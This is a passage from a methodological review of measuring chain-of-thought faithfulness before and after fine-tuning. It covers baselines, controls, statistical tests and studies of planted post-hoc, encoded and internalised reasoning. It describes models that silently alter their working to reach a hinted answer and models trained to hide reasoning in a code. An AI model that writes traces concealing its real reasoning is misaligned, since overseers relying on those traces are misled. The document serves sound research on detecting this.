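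The later stages are easier to compare because those models could all follow instructions and write ordinary traces. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata conflicted with it, and chose the hinted option anyway. This happened in 49% of the cases examined. After preference training, the model no longer expressed this doubt. In 42% of cases, it silently changed a number, a sign or a step so that its working led to the hinted option. In 63%, it reinterpreted the question to make that option correct (some traces did both). These percentages are estimates by Anthropic's Claude, which Dhoot checked against a manual reading.

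The right baseline for a question about preference training is the model after supervised fine-tuning. Compared with that baseline, the traces became less open. Dhoot found the same general pattern, with more noise, on 60 questions from GPQA. But Dhoot tested only one family of models with one simple hint, and the written account of the follow rates is hard to reconcile. In that account, the rate nearly doubles, falls twice by amounts Dhoot calls marginal, and ends below where it started.

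Dhoot also compared each checkpoint's answers with and without a trace. Writing a trace generally helped the model resist the hint. The measured rate of unfaithful behaviour was 0.11 lower with a trace after supervised fine-tuning and 0.13 lower after reinforcement learning. After preference training, it was 0.02 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who tested only the final model would have seen that reasoning helped, but not that the benefit had disappeared at the previous stage.

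### Three planted flaws and a control

Liu and colleagues used several of these baselines together when they built their model organisms of post-hoc, encoded and internalised reasoning. They started each one from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think and measured it before training (step 0) and at four checkpoints up to step 62.

There were three kinds of puzzle. In the first, the model finds the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. In the second, it calculates dates or counts business days. In the third, it finds the largest connected group of ones, or island, in a grid. A different model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15% to 18% of these puzzles without a reasoning trace and at least 92% with one, so the puzzles seemed to require written reasoning.

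For each kind of puzzle, the researchers trained every model organism on 5,000 examples, adjusting only a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They also trained a control on the same puzzles with ordinary traces. If a score changed as much in the control as in a model organism, the planted flaw probably wasn't the cause.

A larger model checked only that the control's training traces led to the right answer, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, does not test faithfulness. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the traces as faithful and verified. The control shows the effect of practising these puzzles with normal-looking reasoning, but the resulting model may not be faithful.

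Liu and colleagues then calculated three scores, all based on the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Let p be that probability after the original trace. The researchers then change one thing and measure it again:

- p₀ is the probability when the prompt tells the model not to reason.
- pₛ is the probability after an equally long trace from an unrelated puzzle.
- pᵣ is the probability after a reworded trace.

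The scores are:

Necessity = (log p − log p₀) ÷ −(log p + log p₀)

Substantivity = (log p − log pₛ) ÷ −(log p + log pₛ)

Paraphrasability = (log pᵣ − log p) ÷ −(log pᵣ + log p)

Each score lies between −1 and 1, and higher is healthier. In a healthy model, Necessity and Substantivity should be clearly positive and Paraphrasability should be near 0. (In places, the paper calls Necessity "Reliance" and Substantivity "Substitutability".)

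Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with the trace and 0.1 without it. The natural logarithms are −0.105 and −2.303, so Necessity is 2.197 ÷ 2.408, or 0.91. This seems right for a trace that makes a large difference. Now suppose the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.90. Necessity is still 0.095 ÷ 0.115, or 0.83, even though the model is nearly certain with or without the trace.

| Probability with trace | Probability without trace | Necessity |
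|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The formula depends only on the ratio between the two logarithms. Near certainty, both logarithms are close to zero, so a small difference in probability can make one ten times as large as the other. A drop from 0.999 to 0.99 therefore scores much higher than a drop from 0.50 to 0.10. The plain logarithmic drop that Resck and colleagues prefer doesn't have this problem. It gives 2.20 for the first row and 0.10 for the second.

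This matters for before-and-after comparisons because fine-tuning often makes a model more confident. Suppose a model's probability without a trace stays at 0.5 throughout training, while its probability with the trace rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Necessity rises from 0.74 to 0.97. Someone who looked only at that score would conclude that the trace had become far more necessary, even though the model is no worse at answering without it and has gained only nine percentage points with it. A control is useful here because one that gained confidence in the same way would show a similar rise.

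### What the training changed

Liu and colleagues compared checkpoints using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual scores. They subtracted each later score from the score at step 0, so a positive d means the score fell. If Necessity averaged 0.30 at step 0 and 0.20 later, with a spread of 0.10, d would be 1.

Compared with the control, d rose as expected for Necessity in the post-hoc model, for Paraphrasability in the encoded model and for Substantivity in the internalised model. The Paraphrasability signal was clearest at the early checkpoints and then weakened, most visibly on the island puzzles. A researcher who tested only the finished model could have missed the encoding, even with the right untuned baseline.

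The accuracy figures raise a doubt about what the researchers had planted. These are the percentages of correct answers at step 0 and at step 62:

| Model | Binary strings | Calendar | Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 97 → 97 | 95 → 91 | 97 → 99 |
| Encoded | 92 → 94 | 85 → 87 | 96 → 61 |
| Internalised | 92 → 98 | 90 → 11 | 92 → 48 |
| Post-hoc | 100 → 99 | 97 → 98 | 98 → 100 |

The internalised model fits its name on binary strings, where it solved 98% of the puzzles even though its training traces were about dates. It solved only 11% of the calendar puzzles, where it also wrote irrelevant text, so it had mostly stopped solving them rather than moved its reasoning inside. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to train the internalised and encoded models without losing accuracy, and suggest that this may explain why some scores moved in unexpected directions.

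### Did the baseline have the same prompt?

Liu and colleagues tested the post-hoc model as they had trained it, with the correct answer in the prompt. Even when they removed the trace to measure Necessity, the prompt still contained the answer, along with an instruction not to reason. Any competent model could copy the answer from that prompt, with or without the special training.

The fair baseline is therefore the untuned model with the answer in its prompt. If the step-0 measurement used an ordinary prompt instead, part of the drop in Necessity came from adding the answer to the prompt but is wrongly attributed to the training.

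The paper doesn't state which prompt the step-0 score used, but it was probably the matching one. According to the appendix, the researchers collected traces for testing with the same prompts they had used to create each model's training data. The accuracy table also supports this. At step 0, all four rows describe the same untuned model, so the differences between them must come from the prompts or from chance. The post-hoc row starts highest on every puzzle, as expected if the answer was already in the prompt. A difference in prompts at step 0 could not explain why d for Necessity kept growing during training, because the prompt stayed the same.

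Even with a matching baseline, the experiment is an easy test of the metric, because it shows only that Necessity falls when a model can read the answer in its prompt. People worry about a model that has settled on an answer internally, with none in the prompt to copy. Researchers could get closer to that case by testing the untuned and post-hoc models both with and without the answer in the prompt. If the post-hoc model still had lower Necessity than the untuned model without the answer in the prompt, the training would have created a habit that doesn't depend on seeing the answer.

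The same model's Substantivity score has a worse prompt problem. For that test, the researchers replaced the post-hoc model's prompt with the internalised model's prompt, which doesn't include the answer. They removed the answer and swapped the trace at the same time, so either change could lower the probability.

### When the starting model is already flawed

Liu and colleagues treat the untuned Olmo 3 Think as healthy, which they concede is an assumption. They define "healthy" as how the model behaved before they planted a flaw.

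Their own plots give some reason for doubt. Paraphrasability should be near 0 in a healthy model, but on the island puzzles it ran from about −0.5 to −0.15 for every plotted model, including the control and the model at step 0. On the calendar puzzles, Necessity stayed between about −0.15 and 0.1, although it should be well above zero for a model that depends on its trace. Olmo may have been able to solve some of these puzzles without a trace, since the researchers had chosen them by testing Qwen. The edits may also have disrupted its answers. Liu and colleagues warn that an edited trace can be less familiar to some models than to others, depending on their training.

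These values are also the study's best argument for measuring the untuned model. The control had no hidden code, yet its Paraphrasability was also negative. Without that result, the encoded model's negative score could have been mistaken for proof of a hidden code.

A hint test points to a different weakness in the same starting model. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares 12 open models and measures how often their traces acknowledge a hint that influenced the answer. Olmo 3 Think 7B did so in 56.9% of cases, one of the three lowest rates, against an overall average of 69.7%. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B reached 81.0%. The exact figures depend on the judging method, and a second method gave higher rates for most of the models. Hint tests and perturbation tests detect different faults, so this result doesn't show that Olmo's traces fail to affect its answers, but it does make Olmo 3 Think 7B an odd choice of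 baseline for faithful reasoning.

A flawed baseline can still reveal a change if the score has room to move. If the untuned model hardly uses its trace, Necessity starts near zero, and training that encourages post-hoc reasoning can't lower it much further. The comparison would then show little harm, and readers could easily conclude that the tuned model is faithful when both models hardly use their traces.

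## How should a gap between a tuned model and its baseline be read?

Imagine that a company fine-tunes a chat model and gives it 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each once with a written trace and once without. The tuned model gives the same answer both times on 164 questions, a match rate of 82%. The untuned baseline does so on 158 (79%). A control-tuned model, which had similar training without the ingredient under study, does so on 162 (81%).

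The tuned model can reach the same answer without its trace on 82% of these questions, up from 79% before training, so training accounts for at most 3 of the measured points. The control rose by 2 points without the ingredient, which leaves 1 point for the ingredient. If the company measured only the tuned model, it might announce that the model's reasoning is "82% post-hoc", which the figure doesn't show.

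The choice of scale can make the gap look larger. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) scores a trace 1 if the model answers differently without it and 0 otherwise, and calls the average score "faithfulness". The tuned model scores 0.18 and the baseline 0.21, so a difference of six questions looks like a 14% fall in faithfulness.

Subtracting a control can considerably change the measured gap. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice and a control copy on correct answers to the same questions. The unmodified model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the control 78.6%, and the copy trained on harmful advice 62.3%. That copy's refusal rate was 24.8 percentage points below the unmodified model's, but subtracting the control's 8.5-point drop leaves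 16.3 points. With only 35 requests, the control's drop could be due to chance.

### Could the gap be chance?

Because both models answered the same questions, the company can compare them question by question:

| | Baseline's answers match | Baseline's answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's answers match | 150 | 14 |
| Tuned model's answers differ | 8 | 28 |

On 178 questions the two models behaved alike, so the evidence for a difference comes from the other 22. If training had no effect on the match rate, each of those 22 would be equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 22 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8. With C(22, k) for the number of ways to pick k questions out of 22:

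p = 2 × [C(22, 0) + C(22, 1) + … + C(22, 8)] ÷ 2²² ≈ 0.29

A split this uneven would therefore happen about 29% of the time by chance. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, show that the exact test is too cautious. Its false-alarm rate is allowed to reach 5%, but never exceeded 3.7% across 9,595 scenarios. They prefer the mid-p version, which here subtracts the probability of a split of exactly 14 to 8 in the observed direction from the exact p-value. That lowers p to 0.21, which is still far from significant.

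An interval is more informative than p because it gives the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well:

Gap = (14 − 8) ÷ 200 = 0.03

Standard error = √[((14 + 8) ÷ 200 − 0.03²) ÷ 200] ≈ 0.023

95% interval = 0.03 ± 1.96 × standard error, or about −1.6 to 7.6 points

The measured gap is 3 points, but the training may have lowered the match rate slightly, left it unchanged, or raised it by more than 7 points.

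Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. If the company treated the two match rates as unrelated, the interval would run from −4.8 to 10.8 points. Miller also warns against treating related questions as independent. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

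Kaplan put the same questions to the same model twice to see how much scores vary when nothing has changed. On a set of 180 questions, about the size of the company's test, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. Kaplan measured how often models gave safe answers, not match rates, but the result suggests that a 3-point gap means little on a test this small.

The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. If the company tested eight unrelated tasks at the 5% level, it would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if training had changed nothing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore corrects for every comparison, including those a researcher might leave out of the write-up.

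### When does a small gap mean no effect?

A p-value of 0.29 doesn't show that training had no effect. If the true effect were exactly 3 points, a test with 200 questions would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

Kaplan reports the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the company, that is about 6.5 points. If the models kept disagreeing at the same rate, the company would need about 950 questions to detect a 3-point effect this reliably, and more than 8,000 to detect a 1-point effect.

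To claim that training made no important difference, the company needs an equivalence test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain the usual method in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. The researcher decides how large a change would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a change that large in either direction. They do if the whole 90% interval lies within the chosen bounds. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end is a separate test at the 5% level.

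Suppose the company decided in advance that a change of less than 5 points would not affect how it uses the traces. The 90% interval for its gap is −0.8 to 6.8 points, which includes 0 and extends past 5. The company therefore needs more data before it can claim either that training changed the match rate or that any change was too small to matter.

With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the 90% interval would be 1.3 to 4.7 points. The company could then say that the match rate had risen, but by too little to matter. Tomek and colleagues point out that both can be true, because a large enough sample can detect very small effects.

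The comparison with the control could give a clearer answer. Suppose 12 questions match only in the tuned model and 10 only in the control. The gap is 1 point, with a 90% interval of −2.9 to 4.9, just inside the bounds. For these two models, the company could rule out an effect of 5 points or more from the ingredient, though not from the training as a whole.

This works only if the company sets its bounds before it sees the results. Otherwise it could choose bounds that fit its interval. Kaplan also uses 5 points as a reference but acknowledges that he did not fix it before the measurements.

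### Repeating the answers and the training

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a question that matches on one run may not match on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Asking each question many times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

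Wang estimates that on a coding test with 164 problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the results question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The company could ask each question ten times with a trace and ten times without, then record how often the answers match. The ten results for each question must count as one observation, or the confidence interval will be far too narrow. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make scores vary more from question to question.

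Even perfect measurements would describe only one tuned model. If the company repeated the training with a different random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples, it would get a slightly different model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained the same model on the same data three times, changing only the seed. On a test of reasoning in Greek, the three versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had been trying to attribute to better data or a different training schedule. However, their models reasoned in Greek with every seed, so the same training can affect some properties more consistently than others.

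How much a model depends on its trace can also vary between training runs. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained small models on school maths problems with five seeds each. They swapped a model's trace for a different one and measured how far the probability of its original answer fell. Among Gemma models that had learned from the same worked solutions, the fall was 0.34 in one run and 0.72 in another. In Kaplan's study, by contrast, two runs on fully harmful advice gave drops of 12.1 and 12.4 points on the main measure.

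The company doesn't know which case is more like its own. If its match rate varied between runs as much as accuracy did in the Greek study, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, then detecting a 3-point effect 90% of the time would take

2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4 ÷ 3]² ≈ 45

training runs of each kind. Few teams can afford that. But even three runs of each would give a rough idea of whether the tuned and control models differ more than repeated runs of the same training do.

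### Comparing models of equal skill

A model that gets better at answering without a trace will usually have a higher match rate. The company can check whether this explains its gap by sorting the questions according to which models answer correctly without a trace:

| Correct without a trace | Questions | Tuned model matches | Baseline matches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 120 | 116 | 115 | +1 |
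| Only the tuned model | 20 | 18 | 9 | +9 |
| Only the baseline | 10 | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Neither model | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Without a trace, the tuned model answers 140 questions correctly and the baseline answers 130. The tuned model has six more matches overall, and five of those come from the two middle rows, where only one model could answer without a trace. On the other 170 questions, the tuned model has 141 matches and the baseline has 140. Most of the gap is therefore associated with a change in which questions the models can answer without a trace, and there is little evidence that the tuned model uses its trace differently.

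The first row can't show much about dependence on the trace, since both models already know the answers. The last row has more room for change, but training that improved the reasoning would lower the match rate there even if the model relied on its trace no more than before. This is because, when a model is wrong without a trace, a match means that it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning.

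The company should also sort the questions using a separate set of no-reasoning answers. If it uses the same answers to sort the questions and to calculate the match rate, a lucky guess affects both.

A commenter in an online discussion of the 2023 tests suggested another approach, which is to compare models of different sizes at checkpoints with equal performance. The untuned baseline is a single model, so the company can't pick a more skilled version of it. But it can save checkpoints while training the tuned and control models, then compare one from each that are equally accurate when they answer without a trace.

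In a similar study, Sullivan and Koller trained each of three base models in two ways, by imitating worked solutions and by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. One method usually gave higher accuracy, so they also took the earlier checkpoint from the better run that was closest in accuracy to the weaker run. They then hid the question and measured how well other models could guess the final answer from part of the trace.

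With Llama as the reader, the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow by 0.24 on the summary measure, and by 0.28 after matching for accuracy. With Gemma, the figures were 0.17 and 0.18. Differences in accuracy therefore don't explain the result. But when the readers were Qwen models from other runs of the same training, the traces from reinforcement learning were easier to follow, by 0.56 before matching and 0.39 after. Part of that advantage may have come from higher accuracy.

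They matched the models on accuracy with a trace. A study of match rates also needs to match them on accuracy without one.

### Separating the writing from the reading

Training might change the traces a model writes, or it might change how the model uses a trace when it answers. An ordinary before-and-after test changes both at once. The company can separate them by having each model answer from its own traces and from the other's. In each case, it checks whether the model that reads the trace gives the same answer as it does with no trace:

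| | Baseline reads | Tuned model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's traces | 79% | 80% |
| Tuned model's traces | 81% | 82% |

The top-left and bottom-right cells are the ordinary scores for the two models.

In the bottom-left cell, the baseline reads the tuned model's traces. Only the text differs from the top-left cell, so the 2-point rise comes from what the tuned model writes. Its traces may be less informative, or they may more often support the answer the baseline would have given anyway.

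In the top-right cell, the tuned model answers using the baseline's traces. The top-left cell uses the same traces, so the two cells differ only in which model answers. The 1-point rise could mean that the tuned model's answers depend less on the traces. It could also mean that its no-reasoning answers have changed, since the score depends on those too.

In this example, the two effects add up to the full 3 points, but they don't always have to. With 200 questions, neither effect is distinguishable from chance. If the match rate were 90% in both mixed cells, each model would be changing its answer less often in response to the other's traces than to its own. Either a private code or an unfamiliar style could cause that.

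In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) collected traces from two small models before and after reinforcement learning on medical calculations, and gave them to the same five outside models. Because the outside models stayed the same, any change in how often they agreed must have come from the traces. After training, agreement between pairs of outside models given the same trace rose from 11% to 39% for traces from a distilled DeepSeek model and from 25% to 46% for traces from a Llama model.

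The readers' accuracy rose from 25% to 44% with the Llama traces but stayed at about 30% with the DeepSeek traces. Traces can therefore affect readers more consistently without making them more accurate. The study didn't use the two trained models as readers, so it doesn't show whether training also changed how those models use a trace.

A crossed design can go wrong if the trace states its answer, because the model reading it can copy the answer. Pal and colleagues had another model remove such statements. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's trace and made them answer immediately. On problems from a mathematics competition, in 94.5% of the cases where a weaker model got the answer right, it first did so only after the trace had stated the answer.

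When Cheng and colleagues let the readers continue the reasoning, 88% of the first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. This setup is useful for studying how models help each other, but it would spoil the company's comparison because the readers would also be writing reasoning. The company should make the readers answer immediately.

Much of the information in a trace is about the problem. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model tried to predict other models' answers. Seeing Llama's trace improved the judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2. If the tuned model responds almost as strongly to the baseline's traces as to its own, the traces may simply contain useful reasoning that any competent model could follow.

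Both mixed cells are necessary because the effect can differ by direction. In *CoT-X* (2025), Qwen3 models benefited more from DeepSeek-R1's traces than DeepSeek-R1 models did from Qwen3's. Sullivan and Koller's results are also a reason to add traces from a second run of the same training. Their Llama and Gemma models were worse at following traces from other runs after reinforcement learning than after imitation. Without that comparison, the company might mistake a difference caused by the seed for an effect of its ingredient.

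### What each pattern permits

The match rate can fall even when a model's reasoning has not improved. In Kaplan's study, one copy of Qwen was trained on data in which 75% of the advice was harmful. It gave safe answers 1.2 percentage points less often than the control when it reasoned first, and 30.4 points less often with reasoning switched off. Its match rate would have fallen sharply because training had damaged its answers without reasoning, while its answers after reasoning had hardly changed. The company should therefore check which of the two sets of answers changed.

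Scores near the minimum or maximum need particular care. Cox and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B answered 87.4% of the anachronism questions correctly without a trace and 87.8% with one, so the trace changed at most 24.8% of its answers. On logical deduction, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6%, so the trace must have changed at least 24.2% of the answers. A training method tested only on the anachronism questions would have little room to raise the match rate, however it affected the reasoning.

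In the table below, a higher match rate means the answers depend less on the trace. "Rise" and "fall" refer only to changes too large to be explained by chance, the control or variation between repeated training runs.

| Pattern | Claim it permits | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Both match rates high, small gap | Neither model needs its trace for most of these questions | An equivalence test, before claiming that training had no effect |
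| Both low, small gap | Both models' answers depend on having a trace | Whether the traces reveal the real reasons, and whether removing them simply confuses the models |
| Match rate rises | Training made answers depend less on the trace | Accuracy without a trace; the rise doesn't show that the traces became less accurate descriptions |
| Match rate falls | Training made answers depend more on the trace | Whether the answers with a trace changed, or only those without one |
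| Shift, and accuracy without a trace also changes | Training changed dependence, but skill may explain some or all of it | Questions sorted by unaided skill, or checkpoints of equal accuracy |
| Shift, and accuracy stays the same | A change in overall skill is an unlikely explanation | The crossed design, and changes in length or format |
| Both near the ceiling (100%) | The models rarely need a trace here; the test could miss a further rise | Harder questions |
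| Both near the floor (about 25% with four options) | Answers with and without a trace agree about as often as unrelated guesses; the test could miss a further fall | Easier questions, and whether the models can answer without a trace at all |

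## What have before-and-after measurements found?

Developers usually fine-tune a model to teach it a subject or raise its scores, and any change in how it uses its reasoning traces is a side effect. Several groups have tested the same model before and after such training, using the untuned model as the baseline. Few of them included a control, and they changed or scored the traces in different ways.

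### Fine-tuning on answers alone

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, an early study, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned copies of each model on medical exam questions (MedQA), common-sense reading questions (CosmosQA) or school maths problems (GSM8K), then tested the copies on all three sets and on a second medical set, MedMCQA. The medical and common-sense training examples gave answers without reasoning. The maths examples included worked steps because training on the answers alone had not raised accuracy.

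Lobo and colleagues call the untuned models "pre-trained", but all three are released chat models, which makes them the right baseline for this fine-tuning.

The main test was early answering, which cut the trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Llama's match rates generally rose after training on MedQA or CosmosQA, so its answers depended less on the later part of the trace. Match rates for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 barely changed. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller weight changes to learn a new task. That may be right, but GPT-4's match rates also had little room to rise, because they were already high before the training, even with only a quarter of the trace. GPT-4 also often solved the maths problems in two steps, which leaves only one place to cut the trace between steps.

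The rise for Llama doesn't look like an accident of one training run. The researchers trained only a small set of weights added to the model. When they repeated the experiment with three different sizes of that set, the match rates on the medical and common-sense questions moved the same way each time.

The meaning of the rise is less clear, because some of the tuned traces contained barely any reasoning. One question was about diagnosing a teacher with a painful, blurry eye. The tuned Llama restated the symptoms and wrote that the patient needed immediate attention, then repeated almost the same thing in step after step. The first quarter of a trace like this contains as much information as the whole, so cutting the rest does not change the answer, even for a model that uses every step.

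The answers did come to depend less on the later steps, perhaps because Llama learned to ignore good reasoning or because it stopped writing any. Giving the tuned model the baseline's traces, as in the crossed design, would help tell these explanations apart. So would counting the repetitive traces and reporting the match rate without them.

The baseline trace for the same question was also poor. It described a sign of herpes simplex infection in a photograph, although the prompt contained no photograph, and then ended with a different option, herpes zoster.

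Two further tests also found changes that are usually interpreted as lower faithfulness. Llama's match rates generally rose in the test that replaced later steps with filler, and fell on average in the test that paraphrased the trace. But Lobo and colleagues paraphrased the end of the trace, where the model normally states its answer, while the 2023 tests paraphrased the beginning to avoid rewording the answer. The paraphrase result is therefore hard to interpret as evidence about a hidden code.

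The copy of Llama trained on maths is the closest thing to a control, and its reasoning declined less in faithfulness than that of the other two. But its training differed from theirs in both subject and format, so the comparison can't show whether the worked steps were the reason.

### When the trace disappears

Fine-tuning can spoil a perturbation test by making the model write broken text or stop writing traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions and checked every 100 training steps whether they still produced a valid trace. A trace counted as valid if it was complete, contained some text, and was clearly separated from the answer.

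The chemistry examples had no trace, as is common in fine-tuning data. A reasoning model normally puts its trace between two tags, so the researchers had to decide how to format examples without one. They tried leaving the tags out and including them with nothing in between. These are the percentages of valid traces at the end of training, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Chemistry, no tags | Chemistry, empty tags | GSM8K, no tags | GSM8K, empty tags |
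|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | – | 60 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0 | 0 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 0 | 71 | 58 | 100 |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 60 | about 60 | 45 | 80 |

Qwen and Nemotron stopped writing valid traces for chemistry questions altogether, while their accuracy on those questions rose to between 50% and 57%. Judged by accuracy alone, the fine-tuning would have looked successful. The damage also spread to GSM8K, which was not part of the training. A formatting choice that many developers would leave at its default made a large difference.

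The tuned models may still be reasoning when the trace is missing. Each chemistry example contained an explanation followed by the answer, so the models may have learned to put their working in the visible response. A perturbation test that edits only the text between the tags would miss that working.

Qwen's results on GSM8K show how much a lost trace can cost. With empty tags in training, it wrote a valid trace for 60% of the problems and got 98% of those right. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so it must have solved only about half of the rest:

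(0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.53

Some of this gap could be due to problem difficulty, if Qwen tended to leave out its reasoning trace on harder problems. But Qwen had clearly not become bad at reasoning when it did reason.

Lost traces can also distort a match rate. Imagine a model that always writes a trace and gives the same answer without it 70% of the time. After fine-tuning it writes a trace for only 60% of questions, and for those the match rate is still 70%. For the other 40% there is nothing to remove, so the answers always match. The overall match rate is now

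0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.82

The score has risen by 12 points, although the model uses its traces exactly as before when it writes them. Researchers who drop the cases without a trace avoid this problem, but their before and after scores then cover different sets of questions.

Twist and colleagues also tried masking, which leaves the empty trace out of the calculation that adjusts the model's weights. The empty tags stay in the training text, but the model isn't directly trained to produce them. Everything else about the training stays the same, so the masked model is a good control. Qwen and Nemotron kept far more of their chemistry traces with masking, so training them to produce empty traces probably caused much of the disappearance of traces.

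For Llama-R1-8B, the conclusion depends on the comparison. The researchers count masking as a success because 62% of the model's chemistry traces stayed valid with masking, against 0% with its default format. But the default format omits the tags that the masked examples included. Ordinary training with empty tags kept 71% valid, so masking itself brought no benefit. It also brought no benefit for Olmo on GSM8K, where masking kept 69% valid and ordinary training with the same tags kept 80%.

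None of these figures measures whether the surviving traces affected the answers. In a small check that used a language model, the researchers found that surviving traces were about as correct as those from before the training, but they note that this doesn't show that the traces affected the answers.

### From a base model to preference training

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) used a different edit for a before-and-after comparison across two stages of post-training. They replaced a model's reasoning with a random chain of reasoning and measured the share of its accuracy that the model lost, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% loss. In a separate test, they left the reasoning alone and added a wrong opinion to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by an incorrect option.

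They applied both edits to three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after DPO. All three saw the same four worked examples in the prompt, because the base model couldn't reliably follow instructions. The averages cover six arithmetic, maths and logic tasks:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost to random reasoning (%) | Accuracy lost to a wrong opinion (%) |
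|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 31 | 39.9 | 36.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 30 | 32.4 | 39.4 |
| After DPO | 28 | 30.1 | 19.7 |

The answers' dependence on the reasoning fell mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training (DPO) then halved the effect of the wrong opinion and left the effect of the reasoning almost unchanged. Fu and colleagues compare the DPO model with the base model when they discuss the drop in opinion-following. The fine-tuned model is the better baseline, and using it makes the measured drop slightly larger.

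All three versions were weak, which limits what the test can detect. After DPO, the model lost 60% of its accuracy on multiplication when given random reasoning, but it had so few right answers to begin with that the drop was not statistically significant.

### Reinforcement learning on 40 puzzles

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favours traces that lead to right answers, so it might seem more likely to make the trace matter to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 kinds of puzzle in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 20,000 examples of one kind of puzzle at a time and compared the traces at the start and end of training.

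Their first metric, causal importance, is a form of early answering. The researchers cut the trace after every token and record pₖ, the probability the model gives to its final answer after the first k tokens. They compare each pₖ with p, the probability after the full trace, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(pₖ, p) = H(m) − [H(pₖ) + H(p)] ÷ 2

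Here m is the average of pₖ and p, and H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. With base-2 logarithms it reaches 1 when one probability is 0 and the other is 1. Causal importance is the average divergence over all the cuts.

A simplified example uses four cuts, one after each quarter of the trace. If the final answer has a probability of 0.25 after the first and second quarters and 0.95 after the third and fourth, the divergence between 0.25 and 0.95 is about 0.42, so the score is (0.42 + 0.42 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.21. The score would be 0 if the probability were 0.95 from the first quarter on, and 0.32 if it stayed at 0.25 through the third quarter. Like the AOC, this score depends on where in the trace the answer appears.

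Their second metric, sufficiency, measures whether someone else could follow the trace. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. A second judge model gave almost identical scores. A low score shows that the trace is unclear without the question, but the trace may still be faithful. For example, "add the second number to the third" may describe the process exactly.

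Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Nineteen is close to the 20 expected by chance, so the count doesn't show that this training generally weakens the role of reasoning, though it is evidence against the common assumption that the training strengthens it.

Puzzles that started with high causal importance were more likely to end with it. The rank correlation between start and end was 0.40 for causal importance, so there were many exceptions, and 0.62 for sufficiency. A correlation of 1 would mean the puzzles kept exactly the same order.

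Yu and colleagues think the model can learn many of these puzzles without reasoning, in which case the reward doesn't shape the trace. They tested this with a control model that had the same training but had to answer immediately. The model trained to reason finished about 5 percentage points less accurate than the control on puzzles where both metrics ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the others. This is good evidence that the scores were low because the model didn't need the traces, not because the test was faulty.

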